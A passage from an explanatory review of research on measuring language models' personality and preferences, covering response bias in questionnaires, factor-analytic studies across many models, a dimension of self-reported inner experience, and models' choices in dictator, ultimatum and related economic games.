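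Response bias could not easily have produced the alphas of 0.95 and above that Serapio-García and colleagues found for GPT-4o on the IPIP-NEO, because 40–60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. In that study, the model was playing different characters. When Meyer and colleagues used the same inventory to compare models without assigned characters, most of that consistency disappeared. The inventory can therefore distinguish the characters a model plays much better than it can distinguish one model's default behaviour from another's.

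### Why choices between gambles do no better

Choice tasks also have a response format, so researchers can't avoid this problem just by looking at what models choose instead of how they describe themselves. For example, a model might choose repeatedly between gambles labelled A and B. If it likes risk, it will pick the riskier gamble under either label. But if it merely tends to pick B, it will seem to like risk when the riskier gamble is B and to avoid risk when that gamble is A. The same equation applies, with $k_j$ recording which label the riskier gamble has.

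The behavioural tasks followed the same downward trend as the questionnaires. When the risky option always appeared in the same position, a preference for that position looked like a consistent attitude to risk. The consistency disappeared in tasks where the option's position varied, one of which had an alpha of −0.52.

There is much less evidence for the results on behavioural tasks than for those on questionnaires. The main analysis included only three tasks, because many others need pictures or a history of earlier choices. In one of the three, the position of the options also depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they can win money and seek it when they can lose money. A model with that pattern could pick the same position throughout the task and seem to have a position bias, even though it had a coherent attitude to risk.

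Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found a different problem with gambles. They asked models to choose between a chance of winning $10 and a smaller certain sum, and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions so that a preference for one position would mostly cancel out. But many models treated the choice as a maths problem and picked the option with the higher expected value. Of the 29 models in the main analysis, 14 had exactly the score of a respondent who always does this, so the task could not distinguish between them. Their choices did differ with prizes of $1,000 or more, but did not predict how risky their advice was.

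### Who was in the panel

Of the 56 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues, 46 were open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, and half of the panel's size range was far below the systems most people use. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Averaged over the instruments with both kinds of item, the absolute bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person.

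That last figure makes the proprietary models look worse than they are, because it compares them with an average of thousands of people. Yea-sayers and nay-sayers cancel out in the average, so it is less biased than most individuals. Compared with the median person on the personality inventory, proprietary models were about equally biased on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, larger size was only weakly associated with lower absolute bias. The correlations were −0.14 to −0.25 and not statistically significant for any trait.

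Even so, the forward and reverse means of the ten proprietary models correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open models. This is possible because the bias share is a ratio, which can be high either because models are very biased or because they hardly differ in the trait. The second explanation might well apply to ten commercial assistants with similar training.

### Dispositions that all models share

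A decomposition of differences between models can't detect anything the models have in common. If every model had an agreeableness of 4.5 on a five-point scale, and their biases ranged from −0.5 to +0.5, the forward and reverse means would correlate perfectly. The formula would then attribute 100% of the variance to bias, even though every model was very agreeable. The 81–90% figure therefore shows how little an inventory reveals about which models are more agreeable than others, but not whether models in general are agreeable. To that extent, the paper's title goes further than the decomposition can support.

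With the bias removed, the average trait estimate could reveal a shared disposition. In this panel, the estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which is evidence against a strong shared profile among these mostly small, open models.

Commercial models show a different pattern. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine deployed models, five times each in English and in Chinese. On average, the models scored above the midpoint on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and below it on social dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. A general lean towards one end of the scale could hardly explain both the high and the low scores, but a habit of giving flattering answers could. The pattern may therefore reflect a shared disposition,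 but it doesn't establish one.

Shao and colleagues could also identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that each model's bias was stable in size and direction, because a consistent tendency to choose high numbers would make a model just as recognisable as a personality would.

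### Is it really bias?

The equation counts any shift shared by raw answers to forward and reverse items as a response to the scale. But a model could disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I am relaxed most of the time" on the grounds that neither applies to software. If its raw answers averaged 1.5 on both kinds of item, the equation would give a trait estimate of exactly 3 and a bias of −1.5, even though each answer was based on the item's content.

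*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires and found that the models differ partly in how readily they endorse statements about feelings and other inner experiences. A model that is reluctant to endorse them would tend to reject both forward- and reverse-keyed items. Some of what Meyer and colleagues call bias may therefore be a consistent policy on self-description. That would still be a property of the model, though not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure. Such a policy can't explain why a model would prefer one position in a choice between gambles, so it probably accounts for only part of the bias.

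Fish and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that some scores reflect more than bias. They tested a more recent sample of 54 models, which six companies released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models took the DOSPERT, which asks respondents to rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things, such as taking a skydiving class. All its items are forward-keyed, so by the standards of Meyer and colleagues it is among the worst possible instruments. The models also wrote advice on 508 dilemmas from real people, such as whether to give up a job for a new career, and another model judged how risky the advice was. Models with higher DOSPERT scores gave riskier advice, which a habit of choosing high numbers would not explain.

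The effect was small. Models that scored one point higher on the seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about five percentage points more often. The highest- and lowest-scoring models were 1.3 points apart, so the expected difference between them is less than seven percentage points. Models from the same company also tended to have similar scores, so the 29 models provide less evidence than 29 unrelated models would.

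Those 29 models remained after Fish and colleagues removed models that failed simple problems about risk or gave inconsistent answers. This filter does not exclude consistently biased models, which give the same answer every time. More capable models were also more consistent on all the instruments, though the evidence was weaker for the $10 gambles. The small open models that make up most of Meyer and colleagues' panel may therefore be a poor guide to current commercial systems.

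The two studies also differed in how much the models could reason before they answered. Fish and colleagues mostly used a medium setting, and when they reduced reasoning to the lowest level, they could no longer detect the link between survey scores and written advice. Meyer and colleagues turned reasoning off when they gave the proprietary models the risk instruments, so some of the bias they measured could come from that setting. But the DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items, so Fish and colleagues can't tell how much bias remains in the scores of models that do reason.

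## The dimensions along which models' answers differ

When Meyer and colleagues separated neuroticism from response bias, they assumed that the neuroticism items belong together, as they do in people. Someone who worries a lot usually gets stressed easily too, and neither answer helps much in predicting how tidy they are. If models' answers don't group the same way, there may be no neuroticism score to correct. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations between items.

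### What five traits would look like in the data

Suppose that five traits cause the answers to a Big Five inventory. The answer to item $i$ then depends on a respondent's levels of all five, $\xi_1$ to $\xi_5$:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \sum_{g=1}^{5}\lambda_{ig}\,\xi_g + \varepsilon_i$$

This is the earlier equation with five traits instead of one, so each item now has five loadings, one for each trait $g$. In a well-designed inventory, each item has a high loading on one trait and loadings near zero on the other four. If the traits are uncorrelated and all variables are standardised, the correlation between two items is

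$$r_{ij} = \sum_{g=1}^{5}\lambda_{ig}\lambda_{jg}$$

Two extraversion items that each load 0.7 on extraversion correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An extraversion item and a conscientiousness item have no trait in common, so they correlate at zero. If we sort the items by trait, the table of loadings has five blocks of high values and low values elsewhere. Human data are messier, but the blocks are usually easy to see.

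In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets the correlations determine the groups. In a confirmatory one, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which trait, sets the other loadings to zero, and calculates how well the resulting model reproduces the observed correlations. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

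Before psychologists can compare the average scores of two populations, they need to establish measurement invariance, which takes three checks. They check first that the items form the same groups in both populations, then that the loadings are equal, and then that the baselines are equal. If developers train chatbots to call themselves compassionate, the baseline of that one item rises. The chatbots' average agreeableness score then rises compared with people's, even if the chatbots are no more agreeable in any other way.

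### Many runs of one model, or many characters

Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, and early studies got them by running a single model repeatedly. In *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) gave two questionnaires to 365 people and three GPT models. They tested each model about 400 times, changing the temperature setting between runs. One questionnaire was the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality dimensions, including honesty-humility. The other measures four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty.

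GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the answers about dark traits had too little in common to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis produced impossible values for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution at all for GPT-4. When Peereboom and colleagues derived the groups of items from the data instead, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whichever trait they belonged to. The human answers mostly formed the expected groups, though with one factor too many and a CFI of only 0.75.

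GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty. But its runs with higher cruelty scores also had higher honesty-humility scores (a correlation of 0.40), whereas in people the two traits are negatively correlated (−0.33). A researcher who looked only at the averages could have wrongly concluded that the model had a cruel personality.

But variation between runs of one model needn't resemble variation between people, as with the hundred runs of GPT-4 on the openness item. A correlation across people can even reverse within one person. Faster typists often make fewer mistakes than slower ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Peereboom and colleagues accept that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population.

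Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, whose group later wrote *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, had already tried varying the character a model is asked to play. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2025, first posted in 2023), they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 different characters, including a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga. They ran the test both with each item in a new conversation and with all items in the same one. They also ran it without characters, by fixing the first answer and letting the model continue from there.

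No model showed the five blocks under any of these conditions. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items. Yet its average alpha was 0.90 to 0.92, slightly above the human figure of 0.87. Alpha can be high even when the traits are mixed up, because it reflects how the items for one trait correlate with each other but not whether they correlate just as strongly with items for the other traits.

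In the confirmatory factor analysis with one factor per trait, the average CFI was at best 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people, so both fell short of the usual standard by about the same amount. When Sühr and colleagues split each trait into its three narrower parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, the human fit rose to 0.90, while GPT-4's fell to 0.55.

A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items, and many of the character descriptions had little to do with the five traits. Serapio-García and colleagues later found much better separation with GPT-4o and 1,250 characters. Sühr and colleagues suggest that a longer inventory or a more capable model could explain such differences. Their study therefore shows that an inventory that is valid for people can be invalid for characters played by a model, but not that it always is.

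More recent evidence makes it unlikely that models simply don't know which human traits go together. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of a small Qwen model while it wrote as characters at opposite ends of 385 trait scales, such as joyful and miserable. They calculated the difference in activity between the two ends of each scale, then measured how similar these differences were across scales. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.77 with the pattern in millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. The model had learned which traits people expect to find together, but that isn't evidence about its own traits.

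### When the respondents are 244 different models

Researchers have to compare many models to find out how they differ by default. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing a language model. The original items were not, but items adapted for models could reach an adequate standard. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

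Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Because the inventory had passed a content review, unsuitable items, such as those about parties, are unlikely to be the main reason.

The 3% figure doesn't mean that the models were indistinguishable. If the other 97% were random noise, a researcher could average 100 scores for each model and reach a reliability of

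$$\frac{100 \times 0.03}{1 + 99 \times 0.03} \approx 0.76$$

which is respectable. But if much of the 97% came from differences between traits that all models share, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism, more scores would just confirm the common profile. In either case, a single Big Five score is a poor way to tell one model from another.

We would expect commercial assistants to score within a narrow range. When Shao and colleagues compared nine models with people, the models' scores on four of the five traits were generally higher and closer together than people's. The two distributions overlapped most on extraversion. Any group of very similar respondents is a bad sample for recovering five factors, because their traits vary little.

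However, a narrow range can't explain why four traits merge. On its own, it would weaken correlations. Something must raise or lower all four scores together. Suppose that two trait scores each consist of a shared part with variance $h^2$ and a separate part with variance $t^2$. Their correlation is then

$$r = \frac{h^2}{h^2 + t^2}$$

so a correlation of 0.92 means that 92% of the variance in each score is shared, leaving 8% for what makes, say, agreeableness different from conscientiousness.

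Training may be responsible for the shared part. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had shifted towards socially desirable traits compared with their base versions. If some models have shifted further than others, they will score higher on all the desirable traits. Response bias could have the same effect on an inventory with few reverse-keyed items. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores don't measure an equivalent of human personality in models, and the merged traits support this conclusion.

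### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues approached this question without assuming any human traits. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, anxiety, inner speech, moral values and religion, presenting each item in a separate conversation.

For each questionnaire, the researchers found the main dimension along which the models' answers differed and scored every model on it. This reduced about 1,350 items to 45 scores per model. They then applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted combination of scores with the most variance. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the 45 standardised scores, and the second for 12.0%. If the scores were unrelated, we would expect the first component to account for only about 8% in a sample of 50 models.

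Models that scored high on this component tended to agree that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset and that they find it hard to put their thoughts into words. Plisiecki and colleagues originally called it the Pinocchio dimension and interpreted it as the degree to which a model presents itself as having experiences. In their more cautious revision of October 2026, they propose that it is a mixture of two tendencies, claiming inner experience and giving socially desirable answers.

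One argument for the first part comes from asking the same models to answer as a typical human. If models know roughly how people answer but differ in whether they apply statements about feelings to themselves, they should disagree less when they simulate a human. They did, and the typical item's variance across models fell by about 61%. The researchers then scored each model, giving the most weight to the items on which disagreement had fallen most, and these scores correlated at 0.86 with the component.

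That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Both scores come from the same answers, and the second is a sum of raw answers with none reversed, so a model that prefers high numbers would score high on it whatever the items were about. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a "prototypical" human may also make answers more uniform for reasons unrelated to experience.

Human ratings provide a more independent test. Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, rated 300 items on six properties:

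- how much the item concerns inner life
- how much it concerns observable behaviour
- how much it concerns beliefs about other people or the world
- how much it depends on a human body or human society
- how pleasant the thing it describes is
- how favourably agreeing with it would portray someone

The researchers had a correlation with the component for 289 of these items. Correlations were higher for items about inner life and lower for items that would make the respondent look good. Both links remained after the researchers adjusted for the items' other properties. A model with a high score is therefore more likely to claim an inner life and less likely to present itself favourably.

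Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how items correlate with the component. Part of the rest is noise, because a model given the same item twice repeated its answer only 70.5% of the time. The students also disagreed a lot about which items depend on a human body or society, though they agreed well on inner life and social desirability.

The response scales probably lowered the figure too. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire about sensitivity to punishment and reward. One of them, "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", is about inner life. On the standard form of this questionnaire, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", so a negative correlation would mean that models with high scores on the component agree with the item. The analysis appears to use the raw direction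 of each scale, so it would count such items against the inner-life interpretation when they should support it.

Even so, some of the unexplained variation may reflect content that nobody rated. The item with the strongest positive correlation is about rarely changing one's mind once it is made up, which isn't obviously a claim about experience. The name "Pinocchio dimension" was probably too specific.

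### Percentages of different things

Each percentage in these studies is a share of a different total, so the studies don't contradict each other, even though one finds that models hardly differ and another finds a powerful dimension of difference.

| Figure | Source | What varies | What the figure is a share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Zierahn and colleagues | All Big Five scores from 244 models | Which model gave the answers |
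| 81–90% | Meyer and colleagues | Differences between 56 models in average agreement with Big Five items | Response bias |
| 47.1% | Plisiecki and colleagues | Differences between 50 models in 45 questionnaire scores | The first component |
| 22.1% | Plisiecki and colleagues | Differences between 289 items in their correlation with that component | Six rated properties |

Standardising scores before principal component analysis removes information about how large the differences between models are. If 50 models differed by only a tenth of a point on every questionnaire, but always in the same order, the first component would still account for 100% of the variance. The 47.1% and the 3% can therefore both be right. We also cannot multiply 47.1% by 22.1% to find how much of the difference between models comes from claims of inner experience, because the 22.1% describes items, not models.

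The 47.1% also depends on the first stage of the analysis, which reduces each questionnaire to its main dimension. This removes much of the noise, along with any other ways in which the models differ on that questionnaire. If the same tendency dominates many questionnaires, the procedure selects it each time. A follow-up paper, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), reanalysed 1,308 individual items from the same 50 models, and the first component accounted for 19.2%. This is the better estimate of how much of the variation in the answers themselves one dimension explains.

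### How training could produce these differences

The follow-up also split the component in two. Scale A covers claims that developers might consider unsafe for an assistant to make, such as those of distress, loss of control and a desire for power. Scale B covers warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning. A model can score low on A and high on B, denying distress but readily claiming that little things make it happy.

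To find out where the differences come from, the researchers compared 67 base models with post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training includes instruction tuning and any later training that turns the network into an assistant. Scores on B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on A rose in some pairs and fell in others, with little change on average. Larger post-trained models tended to score lower on A (a correlation of −0.42), but size was only weakly related to A among base models (+0.11). The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern, so it needs confirming on new models.

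Yea-saying is an obvious alternative explanation. A correlated at 0.89 with a measure of it in the original answers, and the new scales are still not independent of it. But most items on both scales are forward-keyed, so a general increase in yea-saying would have raised A as well as B. The change in procedure is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers had to force base models to choose a number, while most post-trained models answered in their usual chat format. The loadings on B were almost equal in the two groups (0.65 and 0.64), which makes the comparison more credible, although equal loadings don't guarantee equal baselines.

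Closely related models can also be far apart. *should we train llms to be human*, a blog post about the original study, reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were at opposite ends of the Pinocchio dimension, even though they probably share a base model. The post treats such comparisons as exploratory because a model's position may depend on which other models are in the sample.

Suppose receptionists at fifty hotels took a personality inventory while on duty. Some hotels tell their staff to be warm and chatty about themselves, and others forbid any mention of stress. The answers would differ mainly by hotel policy, and the five human traits might be hard to find in them. The policies would still be real. They would persist from day to day and help predict how the staff talk to guests.

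Something similar may be true of models. When Plisiecki and colleagues retested 41 of the original models about eight months later, scores on both scales correlated at 0.93 with the earlier ones. In the quarter of models with the lowest A scores, average agreement with distress items was 0.19 when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they simulated a human. Since these models can produce the human answer when asked to simulate one, their low scores look like the result of a stable, trained policy on self-description. Plisiecki and colleagues leave open whether the policy also changes a model's other behaviour or only suppresses what it reports about itself.

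## Dictator and ultimatum games

A model's statements about itself may reflect how it was trained to describe itself, so researchers also study its choices. Economic games seem well suited to this because they don't ask players to describe themselves. But economists interpret people's choices using assumptions that may not hold for a language model.

### What people do

A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing, since the other player has to accept any division. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Christoph Engel found that people give about 28% on average.

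In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) makes an offer that the second player (the responder) can reject, leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers offer about 40% of the money on average and responders reject about 16% of offers, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues.

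### From choices to preferences

Economists explain these results by assuming that people care about more than their own payoff. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for inequality aversion. If player $i$ receives $x_i$ and player $j$ receives $x_j$, the value of the outcome to player $i$ is

$$U_i = \begin{cases} x_i - \alpha\,(x_j - x_i) & \text{if } x_i < x_j \\ x_i - \beta\,(x_i - x_j) & \text{if } x_i \ge x_j \end{cases}$$

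Here $\alpha$ is how much player $i$ dislikes having less than the other player (often called envy), and $\beta$ is how much they dislike having more (often called guilt).

A dictator who has 100 points and gives away $g$ of them, up to half, keeps $100 - g$ and is ahead by $100 - 2g$. The value of this to the dictator is

$$U = (100 - g) - \beta\,(100 - 2g) = 100(1 - \beta) + (2\beta - 1)\,g$$

Giving away a point leaves the dictator with one point less and narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 40 and an equal split is worth 50, so the dictator gives half. With a $\beta$ of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 60, so the dictator gives nothing.

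A responder who accepts an offer of $s$ points, where $s$ is less than 50, gets a value of $s - \alpha(100 - 2s)$. Rejecting the offer is worth zero. The responder therefore rejects any offer below

$$s^* = \frac{100\,\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

With an $\alpha$ of 1, this threshold is about 33. Accepting 30 points would be worth 30 − 40 = −10, so the responder would reject the offer and get 0.

Even a proposer with no guilt would offer 34 points to a responder with an $\alpha$ of 1, because the responder would reject a lower offer.

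Even for people, the formula is only an approximation. It implies that almost every dictator gives either half or nothing, but many people give something in between. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of these experiments, notes that people also like to increase the total payoff, which inequality aversion does not explain. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) argues that some rejections come from moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ summarise a person's choices but do not establish the motive.

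### A player that keeps no money

Experimenters usually pay people according to their choices, so generosity costs them money, but a language model keeps nothing whatever it chooses. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published studies of models. Four included a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. The ultimatum prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes the tokens as having "real monetary value", though they have it only within the scenario. Some models have declined to play on the grounds that an AI can't accept tokens as payment.

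The Fehr–Schmidt formula takes for granted that players want points. To see what happens without this assumption, let $w$ be the weight a player puts on their own payoff and $b$ the weight they put on being ahead:

$$U = w\,x_i - b\,(x_i - x_j)$$

The player gives half if $b$, the weight it puts on equality, is greater than $w/2$, where $w$ is the weight it puts on its own payoff. With people, economists can set $w$ to 1, because nearly everyone prefers more money to less. If $w$ is close to zero for a model, even a very small $b$ produces an equal split. An estimated $\beta$ is the ratio $b/w$, so a high value could mean that the model puts very little weight on its own points, even if it puts little weight on fairness too.

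But this can't be the full explanation. A responder that cared a little about equality and not at all about its own points would reject almost every unequal offer, since a rejection leaves both players with nothing and so makes their payoffs equal. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the formula to models' choices in 56 versions of the ultimatum game and found more guilt and less envy than in people. The models were generous as proposers and lenient as responders. An assistant trained to be accommodating might well play this way, and so might one that prefers larger totals, because a rejection reduces the total to zero.

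Lenient responders also reveal little about $\alpha$. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used sums of 2 to 10 units to find the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time. If a model accepts even 1 unit out of 10, this shows only that $\alpha$ is at most 1/8, and it could be zero.

### Four reasons to split equally

Models playing the dictator game often give exactly half. They might dislike unequal payoffs, follow a norm learned from human writing, pick 50 because it is a salient number, or guess that the user wants a fair answer. All four explanations predict an even split in the standard game, but their predictions differ when the game changes.

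| Explanation | Change to the game | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal payoffs | Each point given becomes four for the recipient | Give 20, so that both players end up with 80 |
| Salient number | Each point given becomes four for the recipient | Still give 50 |
| Learned norm | The dictator earned the money by working | Give less, because people consider the recipient less deserving |
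| Guess at the user's wishes | The user mentions expecting a selfish choice, without asking for one | Give less |

No single change to the game can settle why a model gives what it does. A model that gives less when the dictator has earned the money might be copying a human norm, or it might itself favor rewarding work. Researchers can also keep the payoffs the same and change the story, as in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026).

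Following a norm is particularly hard to distinguish from guessing what the user wants, because people want models to follow the norm. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate each of 11 ways of dividing £10 would be. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. Some rated the choices of a human dictator, and others rated those of a language model acting on a person's behalf. Both groups gave the equal split the highest average rating.

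However, people rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when a model made them than when a person did, with the largest difference when the recipient got £4. Nearly twice as many people considered giving away all £10 the most appropriate choice for a model as for a person. A model that had learned what people want from it would therefore avoid keeping more than half, and might sometimes keep less.

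In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it is to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. They did not rate rejection as significantly less appropriate for a model than for a person, so the experiment does not clearly show that people want the leniency that models show as responders.

### Early evidence on models' motives

Some of the earliest research on models used dictator games. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) repeated games by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which the player chooses between two fixed allocations. In one game, either both players get 400, or the dictator gets 400 and the other player gets 750. Someone who dislikes inequality picks the first option, while someone who wants a larger total picks the second.

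In a later version of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to favor larger total payoffs, while Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish. But the total in the standard dictator game is fixed, so a preference for larger totals can't explain any equal splits these models make there. When the prompt told the models to care about equality, total payoff or themselves, they mostly chose accordingly. Because they could act on any of these motives, it is harder to tell which one is their own.

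Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people in a behavioural version of the Turing test. They drew one choice made by the model and one made by a person, and checked which was more typical of people. GPT-4 passed overall, though it often played more generously than the average person. A model that always gave half would do well on this test because equal splits are common among people, even though no human population behaves so uniformly. The test also doesn't show why a player chose a split.

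### Changing generosity from inside

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, changed the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. By default, the model gave 46.4% on average in the dictator game. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish. The researchers compared the model's activity under the two descriptions and combined the differences into a single direction. They then removed the description from the prompt and shifted the activity along that direction, toward generosity or selfishness.

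Pushing the model towards generosity increased its giving in the dictator game and its offers in the ultimatum game. It also made the model demand higher offers as a responder. In the trust game, an investor sends points to another player, who receives a multiple of them and may return some. The model invested 16.4% by default, 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed away from it. Its responses to three reasoning questions with numerical answers hardly changed.

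The same internal change affects several games in sensible ways, which counts against the idea that the model has only memorised the number 50. But the direction comes from comparing a generous character with a selfish one, so it may represent how the model plays those characters. It doesn't establish why the model gives almost half when it isn't playing either.

The model invested just 16.4% in the trust game. Points sent in this game triple, so a player who only wanted to benefit others should send more than in the dictator game. A player who wanted equal payoffs should send less, because sending 25 out of 100 leaves both players with 75 if nothing comes back. The model's low investment fits a preference for equal payoffs better, although caution about losing points could also explain it.

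### How steady is the equal split?

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game with ten neutral versions of the instructions, one of which asked the model to "decide how to distribute them between you and a participant". They ran each version ten times, giving up to 100 answers per setting. They varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time. The units included currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. Each model answered freely and then converted its own answer into numbers, so mistakes in that conversion could account for some of the variation.

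Most models' answers centred on an equal split. When they departed from it, they usually gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the sum. Qwen was the exception and kept more for itself more often than the other models did. Inequality aversion can't explain gifts of more than half, because they make the payoffs unequal and leave the dictator with the smaller share. The models may give this much because they habitually put the other person first, or because they guess that people expect it of a model.

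Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but long ones written for commercial chatbots sometimes had large effects. DeepSeek's system prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama clearly more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect on any model. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model tested with a one-line system prompt will behave like the chatbot people use. These differences are not a sign of unreliability if the respondent is the deployed system, including its system prompt.

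Gemini's behavior is harder to reconcile with a stable preference. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although these are the same currency. It also gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout. This rules out the kind of wording effect seen in Gemini, but the equal splits could come from either a preference for fairness or a fixed habit of answering "half".

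The answer format also affects models' choices. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with multiple-choice options, the choices of all four models they tested changed significantly in about half of the games.

### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had no system prompt, and each prompt gave the rules and the moves from any earlier rounds, then asked for the next move. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50 of the 100 tokens, and OpenAI's newest models offered fewer.

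These offers are weak evidence of a preference for fairness. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and a decent offer in a repeated game may be a way to keep the responder cooperative. The most capable models played only against programmed opponents, with a single trial for each combination of game and opponent.

Results from the Nash demand game suggest that the offers don't come simply from a wish for equality. In this game, two players each claim a share of 100 tokens at the same time, and they get what they claimed only if the claims total 100 or less. Anthropic's models claimed 32–41% in this game but kept 50–60% as proposers in the ultimatum game. A player who only wanted equal payoffs would aim for 50% in both. The models might have claimed less to avoid getting nothing, but a proposer who offers too little in the ultimatum game can also get nothing.

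The models differed much more in games about cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Across ten such games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. Models that cooperated more did not ask for less when bargaining, so cooperation and generosity in bargaining may be separate tendencies, and a score from one game shouldn't be used as a measure of general concern for others.

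Choices also depend on what a player believes about the others, how far ahead it plans and how often it makes mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used models' choices in three games about shared resources and risks to estimate preferences, planning and errors together. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, but preferences estimated from 15 standard tests did not do so consistently. Persona prompts gave the models 24 different sets of priorities, so the agreement between games may be partly due to the models consistently following the same instructions.

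### Reading preferences from token probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce. If the only possible answers are A and B, with logits $u_A$ and $u_B$, the probability of A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{u_A/\tau}}{e^{u_A/\tau} + e^{u_B/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists have long used the same rule for people. In a random utility model, a person values option $i$ at

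$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, and picks the option with the highest value. If the noise follows a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the choice probabilities are exactly those above. Economists have to estimate $u_i$ from people's choices, but they can read it directly from an open model.

The equivalence is exact, but it applies to everything a model writes. A model completing "The capital of France is" has a high logit for "Paris", and nobody would call this a preference for Paris. Buchanan and Foster therefore also tested whether the logits behave as values should.

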